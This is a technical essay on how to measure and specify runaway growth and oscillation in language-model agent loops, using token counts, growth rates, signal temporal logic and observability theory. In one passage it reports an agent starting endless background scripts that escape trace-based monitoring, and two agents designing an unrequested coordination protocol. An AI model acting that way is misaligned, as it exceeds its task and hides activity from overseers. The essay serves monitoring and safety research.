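# Choosing what to measure when specifying runaway growth and oscillation in language-model agent loops

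## Agent loops and the missing number

A language-model agent is a program that lets a large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, take actions as well as write text. The model can request a web search, a command on a computer or a message to someone else, and it receives the result as text. After collecting 211 other definitions, Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, settled on a short one, that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The definition includes a goal because a goal implies a stopping condition.

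Some loops never meet that condition. A runaway loop keeps consuming resources or changing its content without advancing its task, and nothing effective stops it. Other loops oscillate, returning repeatedly to the same few states without settling. Detecting either kind automatically requires a criterion, which is a condition on a measured quantity that separates the bad runs from the rest. A boiler has obvious quantities to measure, such as temperature and pressure, but the text that agents exchange does not. One can measure the text's length, its cost, how often it arrives, how much it repeats or how far its meaning has moved, and this choice largely determines which runaway loops the criterion will miss.

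### How an agent loop runs

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program assembles a prompt from its instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model either requests a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder, or returns a message for the user, which ends the cycle. The program carries out each tool call, appends the request and its result to the prompt, and queries the model again.

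Anthropic's documentation for its agent toolkit gives an example in which a user asks for a fix to some failing tests. In the first turn, the model runs the tests and three fail. In the second, it reads the two relevant files. In the third, it edits one of them and runs the tests again, and all three pass. The fourth turn contains only text, and the loop ends. Without limits, such a loop runs until the model finishes on its own.

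Models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words turned into numbers. According to Anthropic's *Glossary*, a Claude token is about 3.5 characters of English, so a 200-token message is about 700 characters, or a solid paragraph. The context window is the largest number of tokens, input and output together, that one model call can handle. Anthropic's *Context windows* lists one million tokens for the company's recent models and 200,000 for the others.

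The model keeps no memory between calls, so Codex resends the whole message history in the prompt each time, and the prompt grows as the work goes on. When the history passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter stand-in, a step called compaction.

A loop can involve more than one agent. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* distinguishes two arrangements. In a hand-off, one agent gives another control of the conversation, as when a triage agent passes a customer to a refund agent. In the other arrangement, a manager agent calls a specialist as if it were a tool and keeps ownership of the reply. Agents can also write to each other by email or in a chat channel, with no manager. The term agent loop covers any process in which a model's output, or the result of an action it took, becomes input to a later model call by the same agent or another one.

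### What a trace records

A trace records one run's messages, model calls, tool calls, results and costs in time order. Any measurement of the run starts from this data. OpenAI's *Tracing* describes a real run in which a main agent gave parts of a job to two subagents. The job took 1 minute 37 seconds. The trace records 11 model responses and 10 tool calls, each with its duration and outcome. The run used 252,468 tokens, of which 249,769 were input and 2,699 were text the models wrote.

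In OpenAI's system, a blank token count means the count is unknown, so a program that reads it as zero will understate the total. The count shown for an agent also excludes its subagents. Anthropic's toolkit has one field for the main loop's usage alone and another that includes subagents. "Tokens used" can therefore mean at least two quantities, and anyone writing a criterion has to specify which one.

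A trace can also miss the activity entirely. In one case study in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a test of agents with real email, chat and file access, someone asked an agent called Ash to keep a file up to date and watch it for staleness. Ash started two background scripts, each an endless loop, and declared the setup complete. The scripts could then run without any model calls, so a record of the agent's calls would make the job look finished.

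### A loop of prices and a loop of sentences

In April 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen watched two pricing programs on Amazon drive up an out-of-print textbook about flies. The AI Incident Database's *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011) preserves his account. Once a day the first seller's program set its price to 0.9983 times the second seller's. Some hours later the second program set its own to 1.270589 times the first seller's new price. If b is the second seller's price on a given day, then the next day it is

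1.270589 × 0.9983 × b ≈ 1.268 × b.

The price rose by about 27% a day, doubling roughly every three days, until it peaked at $23,698,655.93. The next day somebody intervened, and the second seller's price fell to $134.97. If the same two rules had started again from there, the price would have taken 51 daily rounds to pass the old peak.

Price is the obvious variable to watch here, because it was all the programs exchanged and it happened to be a number. The product of the two factors shows whether the loop grows (above 1), shrinks (below 1) or stays level (exactly 1). There were two price changes a day at both the start and the end of the spiral, so an alarm on the volume of activity would not have gone off as the book's price passed a million dollars.

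Loops in which language models exchange text also have dynamics. In *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (2025), two models answered each other from a variety of opening sentences, with no instructions and no shared memory, and many of the conversations became repetitive after some steps. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had seven models debate 20 controversial topics, each with a copy of itself and with other models. Copies of the same model settled into behaviour typical of that model whatever the topic, and in mixed pairs some models pulled their partners towards their own pattern. Ko and Geiping tracked three measures together, namely each debate's path through a space of numerical representations, its stylistic traits and the stances taken. Nothing in the conversations showed which of the three was the counterpart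 of the price.

Another case in *Agents of Chaos* shows how much the choice of measure matters. The researchers told Ash and a second agent, Flux, to act as relays on the chat platform Discord. Whenever one posted a message, the other was to respond with its thoughts and a follow-up question. The exchange went on for at least nine days, so by duration it looks like a clear runaway. But it used only about 60,000 tokens, under a quarter of what OpenAI's unremarkable example used in a minute and a half (even if the two counts do not cover quite the same things). Its output is hard to classify, because the agents also designed a protocol for coordinating with each other and wrote it up as a reusable skill, without being asked to.

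### State, observable, state variable

Some terms from control engineering are useful here if applied carefully. FBSwiki's *System Modeling*, from the companion site to a textbook by Karl Åström and Richard Murray, defines a system's state as a collection of variables that summarise its past in order to predict its future. The measured outputs are separate from the state and may contain much less information.

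*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) defines a single agent's state s(t) at step t as the full context window plus any persistent memory. The harness, which is the software around the model, builds a prompt from s(t). The model receives only the part of s(t) that the harness puts in the prompt, and it samples an action a(t) with probabilities that depend on that prompt. The harness then combines s(t), a(t) and the observed result o(t) into the next state, s(t+1).

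This state is still a little too small to meet the textbook definition. Whether a test passes at the next step depends on the files on disk, and in a loop of two agents, what happens next also depends on the other agent's history and on messages still in transit. Even with all that added, the state determines only the probabilities of what comes next. According to Anthropic's glossary, identical inputs may produce different outputs even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness. The larger difficulty is that a full state may include millions of characters and a file system, and it makes no sense to say that such an object has risen by 10% since yesterday.

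So one measures something smaller, called an observable. This is any quantity computable from a trace, such as the number of messages in the last hour, the tokens used so far, or the share of phrases that have occurred before. There are endlessly many observables, and the state variable is the one that someone chooses to use in the criterion.

In dynamics the term means more than that, since a state variable helps determine the future. The price of the fly book qualifies in both senses, because Eisen could use the two rules and today's price to predict tomorrow's to the fifth significant digit. A text loop rarely has a variable that predicts its future so well. The length of the history comes closest, because at some length the program compacts the history or the model call fails. But length has almost no bearing on whether the next message will contain a new idea. In *Geometric Dynamics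 of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, Tacheny (2025) follows loops through embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. He describes the loops in terms of trajectories and attractors but does not claim that the embedding space is the true state space. The embeddings are a projection, made for measurement, of the text on which the loop runs.

Two runs can have the same value of a chosen variable at one moment and then behave quite differently. If that happens often, the variable still describes what a run has done, but it is a poor basis for forecasts, and so for most alarms, since they usually depend on a forecast of some kind.

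### Who needs the number

Two people need this number, in different circumstances. The first is a tester, who runs agents in simulation to find starting conditions that send them into a loop. The tester has the complete trace of every finished run and can rerun any starting condition. A yes or no for each run gives the search little guidance, so the tester would like a quantity that also shows how close a harmless run came to failing. This is the idea behind robustness, a measure from temporal logic.

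An operator running agents for real users must judge a run while it is still going, using only the record so far, and that record may come late. OpenAI's system builds the trace after a turn ends, and token counts can arrive even later. If an agent got stuck in a turn that never ended, there would be no finished trace, and the operator would have to work from the live stream of events.

False alarms are also a problem for the operator. The nine-day relay in *Agents of Chaos* was an attempt to reproduce an earlier incident. In that incident, two agents seemed to be answering each other without end, and their owner panicked and took one of them down. In fact, a user had been prompting them every few messages to write more. The owner could not tell from watching the messages go back and forth whether the loop was sustaining itself or a person was keeping the conversation going.

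Inspecting an agent's code before it runs can show what the program could do, but not whether a particular run will go badly. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that looks for feedback paths that can repeatedly trigger costly or growing actions with no effective bound. Across 6,549 agent projects, Hou and colleagues confirmed 68 such failures in 47 projects, and 14 of the 68 were conversations between agents with no limit on turns. This is useful work, and a missing limit is a fault even if no run ever exposes it. But the same unbounded code can produce one conversation that finishes its job in ten minutes and another that continues for a week without progress. The paper explicitly excludes cases where the content's lack of progress is the only fault. Adding a limit doesn't settle which runs are bad either. In Anthropic's example of the failing tests,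 a cap of two turns would have stopped the agent just before it made the fix.

### An invented pair of conversations

In this invented example, an analyst agent and a checker agent take turns sending messages as they prepare a report. Together they send one message a minute, each 200 tokens long. Each message takes one model call, and each call resends the whole conversation history. If we ignore instructions and tool definitions, the history is the entire input.

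The report contains one figure that both agents treat as unconfirmed. The analyst asks the checker to confirm it, the checker asks the analyst to confirm it first, the analyst responds with another request, and so on. Each request is polite, sensible and worded differently, so no sentence repeats. Neither agent ever confirms the figure, and the conversation has no length limit.

A healthy version of this conversation has the same two agents, message rate of one a minute, message length of 200 tokens and resending of the history. But it starts with a list of 100 open items, and each message closes one. After 100 minutes the list is empty and the agents stop. Until then, a clock and a token counter would give identical readings for the two conversations.

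## What a quantity must do to carry a criterion

A message counter is not enough to distinguish the stuck conversation from the healthy one, or even to determine whether either is growing. A single counter yields several quantities, and whether a conversation counts as growing depends on which one is used.

### Level, rate and growth rate

The level x(t) is the reading at time t, such as the number of messages sent so far. The rate is the change in level per unit of time over a window of length w, or (x(t) − x(t−w)) / w. The growth rate is how fast the quantity multiplies, and can be conveniently measured as log x(t) − log x(t−w), which depends only on the ratio of the two readings. With logarithms to base 2, a growth rate of 1 means the quantity doubled during the window, and 0 means it ended at the level where it started.

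In the stuck conversation, the level is 100 messages after 100 minutes and 10,080 after a week. The rate stays at one message a minute, so its growth rate is zero. The conversation is a runaway loop, and it counts as divergent if divergence means a level that passes every bound. A criterion that requires a rising rate would classify it as stable, and would also miss every other loop that wastes resources at a steady pace. Such a criterion can catch a cascade, in which each message sets off more than one further message.

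Going back to the level does not solve the problem, because every running total eventually passes any limit in a service that never stops. If a healthy help desk staffed by agents handles 1,000 messages a day, its total reaches a million on day 1,000. A limit on the total can serve as a budget for a single job of known size, but in a permanent service the total mostly reflects how long the service has been running.

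Prometheus, a common monitoring system, builds in this distinction. In its manual, *Metric types* separates counters, which can only increase or return to zero on a restart, from gauges, which can go up and down. The number of messages sent so far is a counter, and the number waiting for an answer is a gauge. Because a restart resets the counter, an alarm set at a million on the raw count may never go off if the service restarts every night, whatever the agents do. Prometheus' *Understanding metric types* describes a function that calculates a counter's increase per second over a recent period.

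The price of the fly book behaved like a gauge because it could fall, and it eventually did. Its level was therefore worth watching directly. The price grew by about 0.34 doublings a day.

### Signal temporal logic

Someone must still state which patterns over time count as failure, even when there is a number for every time step. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, describes specification as the bottleneck in making agents safe. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language had the right meaning. The review defines safety properties, such as logging in before reading data, as formulas over events that either happen or do not, but specifying growth requires a logic that also handles numbers.

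Maler and Nickovic (2004), in *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals*, introduced what is now known as signal temporal logic (STL). An STL formula compares signals with thresholds, as in x ≥ 5, and joins the comparisons with "and", "or" and "not". It can require a comparison to hold "eventually" (at least once in a given interval) or "always" (throughout the interval). In a later article, Maler and Ničković give the example of a signal whose absolute value must always stay below 6. Within 600 time units of a trigger, the absolute value must also drop below 1 and stay there for at least 300 time units.

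An STL formula has a numerical robustness as well as a true-or-false verdict. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) sets out the rules for calculating it. The robustness of x ≥ 5 is x − 5, so a reading of 7 gives 2 and a reading of 4 gives −1. "Not" reverses the sign. "And" takes the smaller of two values, because both parts must hold, and "or" takes the larger. Likewise, "always" takes the smallest value in its interval and "eventually" takes the largest.

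A positive result means that the run satisfies the formula, and a negative result means that it does not. According to *Robust Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications using Average Space Robustness* (2016), the readings can shift by at least the result's magnitude before the verdict changes.

A tester can use this number to guide a search. Maqbool and Roßmann (2023), in *Finding Needles in Haystack*, looked for dangerous moments in simulated motorway driving, where a second vehicle cuts in ahead of the car under test. Their formula required the time to collision to drop below one second at some point. A run whose closest moment was 1.2 seconds from a collision has a robustness of −0.2, and one that never came closer than 5 seconds has −4. The search started with a grid of 64 simulations and used their robustness to pick more in batches of ten. Because the formula described the failure,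 higher robustness meant a more dangerous run. The two criteria below follow the same convention.

### A growth criterion

Plain STL compares a signal with fixed thresholds and cannot compare it with its own earlier values. Dluhoš, Brim and Šafránek (2012), in *On Expressing and Monitoring Oscillatory Dynamics*, discuss this limit and a way round it, which is to compute derivatives beforehand and supply them as extra signals. For growth, the extra signal is

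g(t) = log₂ x(t) − log₂ x(t−w).

Suppose a team of agents sends 10, 10, 20, 40, 60 and 120 messages in six successive ten-minute windows (the numbers are invented). Let x be the number of messages per window and w be one window. The criterion is:

always, in windows 3 to 6, g ≥ 0.5.

A g of 0.5 is growth by a factor of about 1.41, so any run that meets the criterion has at least quadrupled its message rate over the four windows. In this run, g is 1, 1, 0.58 and 1. Subtracting 0.5 from each and taking the smallest result gives a robustness of 0.08. The run narrowly meets the criterion, and would have failed it with 56 messages in the fifth window instead of 60.

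| Signal | Readings, windows 1 to 6 | g, windows 3 to 6 | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages per window, growing team | 10, 10, 20, 40, 60, 120 | 1, 1, 0.58, 1 | 0.08 |
| The same with a weaker fifth window | 10, 10, 20, 40, 50, 120 | 1, 1, 0.32, 1.26 | −0.18 |
| Messages per window, stuck conversation | 10, 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | −0.50 |
| Running total, stuck conversation | 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60 | 0.58, 0.42, 0.32, 0.26 | −0.24 |

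The run with the weaker fifth window fails the criterion, but its score tells a tester that it came much closer than the steady conversation did. The last two rows describe the same conversation. On its running total, it looks nearer to runaway growth than on its rate, and a criterion covering only windows 2 and 3 would have counted it as a runaway. Any total grows fast in proportion while it is still small. A growth criterion therefore belongs on a rate or a gauge. (An empty window needs special treatment, because zero has no logarithm. Adding one to every count avoids the problem but understates growth from small numbers.)

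An operator can only check past windows during a run, so the test becomes whether g was at least 0.5 in each of the last four. *RTAMT* (2020), which presents software for computing robustness during a run, defines a version of STL that refers only to the past. An alarm based on this test goes off only after the growth has lasted forty minutes. Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*, try to warn earlier by predicting the rest of the run and using earlier runs to put an error margin on the prediction. Their guarantee assumes that the new run comes from the same distribution as the earlier ones. For agents, a new model or kind of task could break that assumption.

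### An oscillation criterion

Dluhoš and colleagues treat a system as oscillating when it keeps revisiting certain states. In *Signal-Based Properties of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Boufaied, Jukss and colleagues define a full cycle as the passage from one peak to the next through a trough, or from one trough to the next through a peak. They characterise it by its amplitude and period.

Suppose one agent keeps shortening a document and another keeps restoring the cuts. After six successive edits the document is 800, 500, 820, 480, 790 and 510 words long. A criterion for this pattern is:

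always, for edits 1 to 5, the length is at least 700 words at this edit or the next, and at most 600 words at this edit or the next.

In the first pair of edits, 800 is 100 words above the upper threshold and 500 is 100 words below the lower one, so the pair scores 100. The other four pairs score 100, 120, 90 and 90. The robustness is the smallest of the five scores, 90 words. If the two agents had compromised and produced lengths of 800, 500, 740, 580, 680 and 640, the robustness would have been −40 words.

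The fixed thresholds are a weakness because, if the document gets longer while the agents keep quarrelling, both the peaks and the troughs may end up above 600 words and the criterion will no longer hold. A more general version would compare each peak with the one before it. Dluhoš and colleagues extend STL for such purposes with an operator that stores a value for later comparison. *Robustness Analysis for Value-Freezing Signal Temporal Logic* (2013) notes that tests of exact equality have little practical value because a small perturbation can overturn them, so the comparison also needs a tolerance. A few words is enough for lengths, but it is much less clear how close in meaning two drafts should be to count as the same.

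A quantity can also return to an earlier value without the loop returning to an earlier state. Identical drafts have the same length, but two drafts of 800 words can have entirely different content. Two agents that improve a text by repeatedly adding material and then trimming it would produce the same sawtooth in word count as two agents that keep returning to the same drafts.

### Tests for a candidate

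Both criteria can be applied to almost any series of numbers, so most of the difficulty is in choosing the series. First, the quantity needs a value at every step, which rules out a grade for the final answer. *AgentLTL* (2026) illustrates this with two runs of an agent that answers questions about code. The prompts and final answers were identical, but in one run the agent answered without making any retrieval calls.

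Checking only the final state can also miss violations that are undone during the run. *Specification-based Security Evaluation of Real-World Agents Tool-Calling* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a script that creates an unauthorised folder, which a later clean-up step removes. Neither the text log nor the final state reveals the violation. Recording the whole environment after every action would be impractical, so the paper's system checks only the facts that the specification mentions. Anyone monitoring loops can do the same, but they have to choose the variable before the run starts.

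Ease of collection also explains why some quantities are popular. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for Generative AI Metrics*, from a project that standardises software telemetry, recommends a token measure wherever the count is readily available. In *Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems* (2026), the developers used a tracing tool to collect duration, cost and token use. They also monitored runs live during development to find repeated tool calls and agents that made no progress towards a report. A language model can instead read the trace and judge it, but each reading then requires an extra model call. This may also work poorly, since *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (2026) found that models acting as judges struggled with patterns that extend over time, and recommends formal monitors instead.

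A threshold set on one task should also be meaningful on the next. Fifty thousand tokens is a lot for answering a greeting and very little for a day of programming. Growth rates help because they have no units, although even going from one message to two counts as a doubling. But the best threshold can vary even when the scale is the same. *Confidence over Time* (Mao, Venkat and colleagues, 2026) applied STL to a model's confidence, which always lies between 0 and 1, at each step of its reasoning. Even with the formula fixed, the best thresholds varied a lot from question to question, while the time settings stayed comparatively stable. If the same holds for agent loops, which can't be assumed, a window length would transfer between tasks better than a growth threshold.

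A growth criterion also assumes that one direction is worse. Spending fits, since more is worse, other things being equal. The amount by which each message differs from the last does not fit, because too little difference suggests repetition and too much suggests that the agents have strayed from the task.

Finally, the quantity should be hard to change without a real failure. A request for a very long story raises the token count without causing a loop, and a search that rewards high counts will find such requests. Operators face the same problem without any search whenever heavy traffic or a more verbose model raises the numbers.

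### Quantities that cannot diverge

An oscillation criterion needs a quantity that can return to earlier values, so a running total is unsuitable because it never goes back once it has changed. Many natural measures of text are unsuitable for a growth criterion because they cannot keep growing. For example, the share of phrases in each message that have occurred before always lies between 0 and 1, and similarity scores between embeddings are also bounded.

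If the share starts at 0.1, it can grow at most tenfold, or 3.32 doublings. Each window with g ≥ 0.5 adds at least half a doubling, so the condition can hold for at most six windows in a row. In general, a quantity that starts at m and cannot exceed M can meet a growth threshold of θ for at most log₂(M/m) / θ consecutive windows. A criterion that requires more can never be met, even if the agents end up repeating every phrase. Once the share reaches 1 and stays there, its growth rate is 0, the same as that of a healthy steady signal.

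One replacement is path length, the sum of the absolute changes from step to step. For a share that swings between 0.2 and 0.8, path length grows by 0.6 a step and reaches 60 after 100 steps. It has no upper limit, so it can diverge even when the share stays bounded. But because it is a running total, random jitter of 0.01 a step will eventually take it past any bound. A better measure is the path covered in each window, compared with a random baseline, the path that undisturbed runs cover through sampling alone. The path per window is bounded again, so it can reveal movement that never settles but not movement that keeps accelerating, and it is zero for a share stuck at 1.

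The time spent outside an acceptable region does catch that case. If a share below 0.5 is acceptable, the quantity is the number of consecutive steps since the share was last below 0.5. It rises by one each step while the agents keep repeating themselves and returns to zero when they stop. A higher value is clearly worse, and plain STL can express the condition ("always, in the last 60 steps, the share is at least 0.5"). Someone has to choose the boundary, and the steps counted have to be consecutive, because the total time outside the region would keep growing in any long-lived service that has an occasional bad minute.

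### What the measured variable can recover

In control engineering, the theory of observability deals with what one measurement can reveal about a whole system. Rudolf Kalman introduced the concept for linear systems around 1960. A system is observable from a measurement if a finite record of that measurement determines the system's initial state. Under this definition, a system is either observable or not. Christophe Letellier, Luis Aguirre and others later developed a graded version for nonlinear systems, where the choice of variable can matter a great deal. In *Influence of Measured Time Series in the Reconstruction of Nonlinear Multivariable Dynamics*, Letellier and Aguirre (2002) stress that the choice matters despite Takens' theorem, which shows that a single typical measurement is enough to reconstruct the dynamics if one uses enough dimensions.

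Aguirre, Portes and Letellier (2018), in *Structural, Dynamical and Symbolic Observability*, explain the graded version with the Rössler system, a standard example of chaos. Three quantities drive one another:

x′ = −y − z

y′ = x + ay

z′ = b + z(x − c)

A prime marks a rate of change, and a, b and c are constants. If an instrument records only y, the record also gives y′, so the second equation yields x = y′ − ay. The record of x then gives x′, and the first equation yields z = −y − x′, so y determines the full state everywhere. If the instrument records only z, the third equation yields x = c + (z′ − b)/z, which fails at z = 0 and magnifies small errors near it. Aguirre and colleagues call such places "blind regions". Their observability coefficient, which is 0 for an unobservable system, averages 0.133 for y, 0.022 for x and 0.006 for z. It ranks variables only within one system, because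 coefficients from different systems are not comparable (*Control and Observability Aspects of Phase Synchronization*, 2017).

Using a further derivative of z removes the blind region, in line with Takens' theorem, but noise can spoil a reconstruction that works in theory. *Differential-Embedding Reconstruction of Dynamical Systems from Scalar Time Series* (Shaa and Guet, 2026) reconstructs two chaotic systems, the Rössler and the Lorenz, from x alone. With clean data, the forecasts were long for both. With 15–30% noise, even the best forecasts for the Lorenz system were short.

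The basic idea of observability also applies to text. For their first 100 minutes, the stuck and the healthy conversation produce the same message record from different starting states, so we cannot tell from the record which conversation produced it. Its rate and growth rate do not help, because both are computed from the same record. Aguirre and colleagues make the corresponding point that in dynamical systems, extra dimensions can remove a local blind region but do not help if the system is unobservable from the chosen variable.

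The coefficients do not apply to conversations. They require the system's equations, which nobody has for a conversation, and assume smooth, deterministic motion in a fixed number of dimensions, which conversations lack. In *Assessing observability of chaotic systems using Delay Differential Analysis*, Gonzalez, Lainscsek and Sejnowski (2020) offer a method for systems with unknown equations, which they say is often the case for social and biological networks. They fit a short equation to each recorded variable and treat a smaller error as a sign of better observability.

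This ranking could go badly wrong when applied to agent loops. The running total of messages in the stuck conversation is a straight line, which such an equation can fit with no error, so it would rank first even though no one could tell from it whether anyone had confirmed the figure. The method was designed for chaotic signals, so this is hardly a fair complaint against it, but a variable's predictability is a poor guide to its usefulness here. Aguirre and colleagues regard measures computed from data as only indirect evidence of observability.

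A cruder test for text is to take pairs of runs known to differ in the way that matters, record the candidate variable in both, and see whether its values differ. In the invented pair of conversations, the number of open items differs after one message. An alarm for runaway loops needs only a small part of the state, namely whether the task is advancing, so the variable doesn't have to recover the rest. *Functional observability and subspace reconstruction in nonlinear systems* studies this kind of partial recovery and gives a condition that researchers can check before they collect data.

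## Tokens and model calls

Model providers report the tokens used in every call, because they charge by the token. The counts have the same unit at every step and take no extra work to collect, so they are obvious candidates for a state variable. They cannot distinguish the stuck conversation from the healthy one while both use tokens at the same rate. They might still show that a loop is growing, or that it has used more tokens than its task should need.

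### What the counters count

Input tokens are everything the model reads in one call, including instructions, tool definitions and history. Output tokens are what it writes, including its reasoning. Cached tokens are input tokens that repeat the beginning of an earlier prompt, so the provider can reuse its earlier computation and charge less. The call count is the number of times the program queries the model. One model call can request several tool calls or none, so tool calls need their own counter.

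*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) covers about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used Claude Code and Codex for their daily work. The models read 54.9 billion tokens and wrote 187 million, or almost 300 tokens read for each one written. About 96% of the input came from the cache. In the logs, Claude Code's input-token field excludes tokens read from or written to the cache, while Codex's total includes cached tokens, so comparing the two fields directly could produce an error of more than a factor of twenty.

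Counting only fresh input, the part that did not come from the cache, would avoid most of the repetition. But providers keep a cache for a limited time, and Zhu and colleagues found that most cache misses came after the user had paused to read, think or type. The provider then processes the old history again as fresh input, so a long pause by the user can look like a burst of activity by the agent.

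### Quadratic growth, then a straight line

In the invented conversations, each message is 200 tokens long. If the opening request is another 200, the first call reads 200 tokens, the second reads 400, and call n reads 200n. Together, N calls read

200 × (1 + 2 + … + N) = 100N(N + 1)

tokens. For 100 calls that makes 1,010,000, although the agents have written only 20,000. With a perfect cache, 990,000 of the tokens read would be cached and only 20,000 fresh.

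*Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?* (2026) gives the general formula. If every call resends a fixed prefix of F tokens and the history grows by h tokens a turn, then R turns read

RF + hR(R − 1)/2

tokens. (The invented conversations have F = h = 200.) The paper also defines a turn elasticity, the percentage by which input rises when the number of turns rises by 1%. It approaches 2 in long runs, which is what one expects of quadratic growth. After 100 calls of the invented conversation it is already 1.99.

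Text that an agent reads early therefore adds more to a run's token total than text it reads late. *TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact rule for joining two stretches of a run. If the earlier stretch lengthens the prompt by g tokens and the later one contains n calls, those calls process n × g extra tokens in total. In a run of 100 calls, a 5,000-token file adds 450,000 tokens if it enters the history after call 10, but only 50,000 if it enters after call 90.

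Exponential growth multiplies a quantity by the same factor every fixed number of calls. The input tokens of a loop that resends its history do not grow this way as long as its messages have a maximum length, so Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) use the term loosely in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* when they attribute the expense of coding agents to "exponential growth of input tokens". For the growth to be exponential, the messages would have to grow in proportion to the history, as they would if an agent quoted the whole conversation in every reply. Starting from 200 tokens, such a loop would overflow a million-token context window after 13 doublings.

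Quadratic growth also ends when the window is full. At 200 tokens a message, a 200,000-token window fills at call 1,000, after nearly 17 hours. What happens next depends on the harness, and sometimes the call fails. *GeoGuesser Bench* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that explore street-level photographs to work out where they are or to find nearby objects. For one model on the object-finding task, the median input rose from about 1,100 tokens at the first step to 32,600 at the fortieth. Across the benchmark, 93 runs ended because the request exceeded the provider's size limit.

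If the harness drops old messages instead, every later call reads a full window and the total rises in a straight line. *Your Token Is Gone* (2026), which proposes a way to make scammers' language-model systems waste tokens, gives the example of a system that kept putting its latest draft and its own criticism of it back into the prompt. The system used 6,976 tokens in the first five rounds, but from round 15 every call reached the 32,768-token limit. The total after 50 rounds was 1,333,546 tokens. Assuming one call per round, the rounds with a full window account for 88% of that total.

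The shape of the curve thus depends largely on how the harness builds its prompts. *Agentic Context Management* (2026) points out that with a fixed budget of W tokens per call, n calls read only nW. In its example, with 500 new tokens a turn and a budget of 4,000, resending everything uses about 6 times as much input over 100 turns and 13 times as much over 200. *Green SARC* (2026) proves the quadratic result for loops that resend their full context. But when it replayed 8,902 real chatbot conversations, the total input grew more slowly than a quadratic curve would. (Those were conversations with people, so they say little about unattended agents.)

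### What this does to a growth criterion

The growth criterion defined earlier requires g, the number of doublings per window, to be at least 0.5 in each of windows 3 to 6. With ten-minute windows, the first hour of the stuck conversation gives these results:

| Signal | Readings, windows 1 to 6 | g, windows 3 to 6 | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls per window | 10, 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | −0.50 |
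| Output tokens per window | 2,000 in every window | 0, 0, 0, 0 | −0.50 |
| Input tokens per window | 11,000, 31,000, 51,000, 71,000, 91,000, 111,000 | 0.72, 0.48, 0.36, 0.29 | −0.21 |
| Total input tokens | 11,000, 42,000, 93,000, 164,000, 255,000, 366,000 | 1.15, 0.82, 0.64, 0.52 | 0.02 |

Only the running total meets the criterion, and it does so narrowly. Its g falls to 0.44 in the seventh window, so an operator checking the last four windows would get one alarm after an hour and no more for as long as the loop continued. The healthy conversation would set off the same alarm. Any criterion that requires a fixed growth factor per window has this problem with quadratic growth, because a steady addition shrinks relative to the amount already there. Once the context window is full, input per measurement window stops growing.

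A criterion could instead require input per call to keep rising by some number of tokens. This would hold throughout the quadratic phase, but also during nearly all ordinary work. In the sessions that Zhu and colleagues collected, the input was longer than at the previous call in 99.6% of Claude Code's steps and 96.6% of Codex's. One could also compare each total with the total at half as many calls and look for a ratio near four. This would reliably detect quadratic growth, but it would show only that the harness resends the history.

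Input per call is also a poor measure of oscillation. It follows a sawtooth because compaction sharply shortens the prompt, which then grows again. Zhu and colleagues identified at least one compaction in 9.7% of sessions, and those sessions averaged 3.7 compactions each. A criterion based on repeated swings between long and short prompts would flag long sessions whether or not anything was wrong with them.

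### How much token use varies

The alternative to a growth criterion is a threshold, which triggers an alarm when a run has used more tokens than a normal run of its task would. Setting the threshold requires knowing how much token use varies among normal runs.

Bai and colleagues ran eight models from 2025 four times on each of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents fix real faults in software projects. On average, when a model attempted the same problem four times, the run with the most tokens used only about twice as many as the run with the fewest. Other papers often repeat the study's finding that runs of the same task can differ by up to 30 times in total tokens, but that is the largest difference across thousands of combinations of model and problem.

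Smékal (2026), in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, measured the ordinary spread more closely by running every setting 15 times. The 2,700 runs, all with the model Kimi K3, covered five SWE-bench tasks, each with twelve task descriptions and three levels of thinking effort. Reruns of an identical description had a median geometric standard deviation of 1.34 in cost, which closely tracked tokens. If costs are roughly lognormal (their logarithms follow a bell curve), about two thirds of reruns fall between the typical cost divided by 1.34 and the typical cost times 1.34. The most expensive of four such runs would usually cost about 1.8 times as much as the cheapest, so the two studies agree quite well.

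That ordinary spread would essentially never produce a thirtyfold difference. The difference more likely comes from runs that took a different course. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) describes how one differently sampled token can change the action that the program reads from the model's output, which changes the result that comes back, so that every later call starts from a different state. An agent that opens the wrong file early on may spend the rest of the run on it.

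More tokens do not reliably bring more success either. When Bai and colleagues ranked the four runs of each problem by cost, accuracy rose a little from the cheapest run to the next and then levelled off. The expensive runs viewed and edited the same files again much more often, which suggests that part of the extra cost came from unproductive repetition. Repeated actions are a separate candidate variable. *GABench* (2026), a benchmark of graph-analysis tasks, also found no consistent link between tokens and success. On its open-ended questions, success stayed below about 12% despite large differences in token use.

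High token use is some evidence of trouble, but the strength of that evidence depends on the model. Bai and colleagues compared 230 problems that every model solved with 100 that every model failed. GPT-5 used less than half a million more tokens on the failed problems, while Kimi-K2 used about two million more. An agent that gives up early can also fail without using enough tokens to be noticed.

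### Setting a threshold

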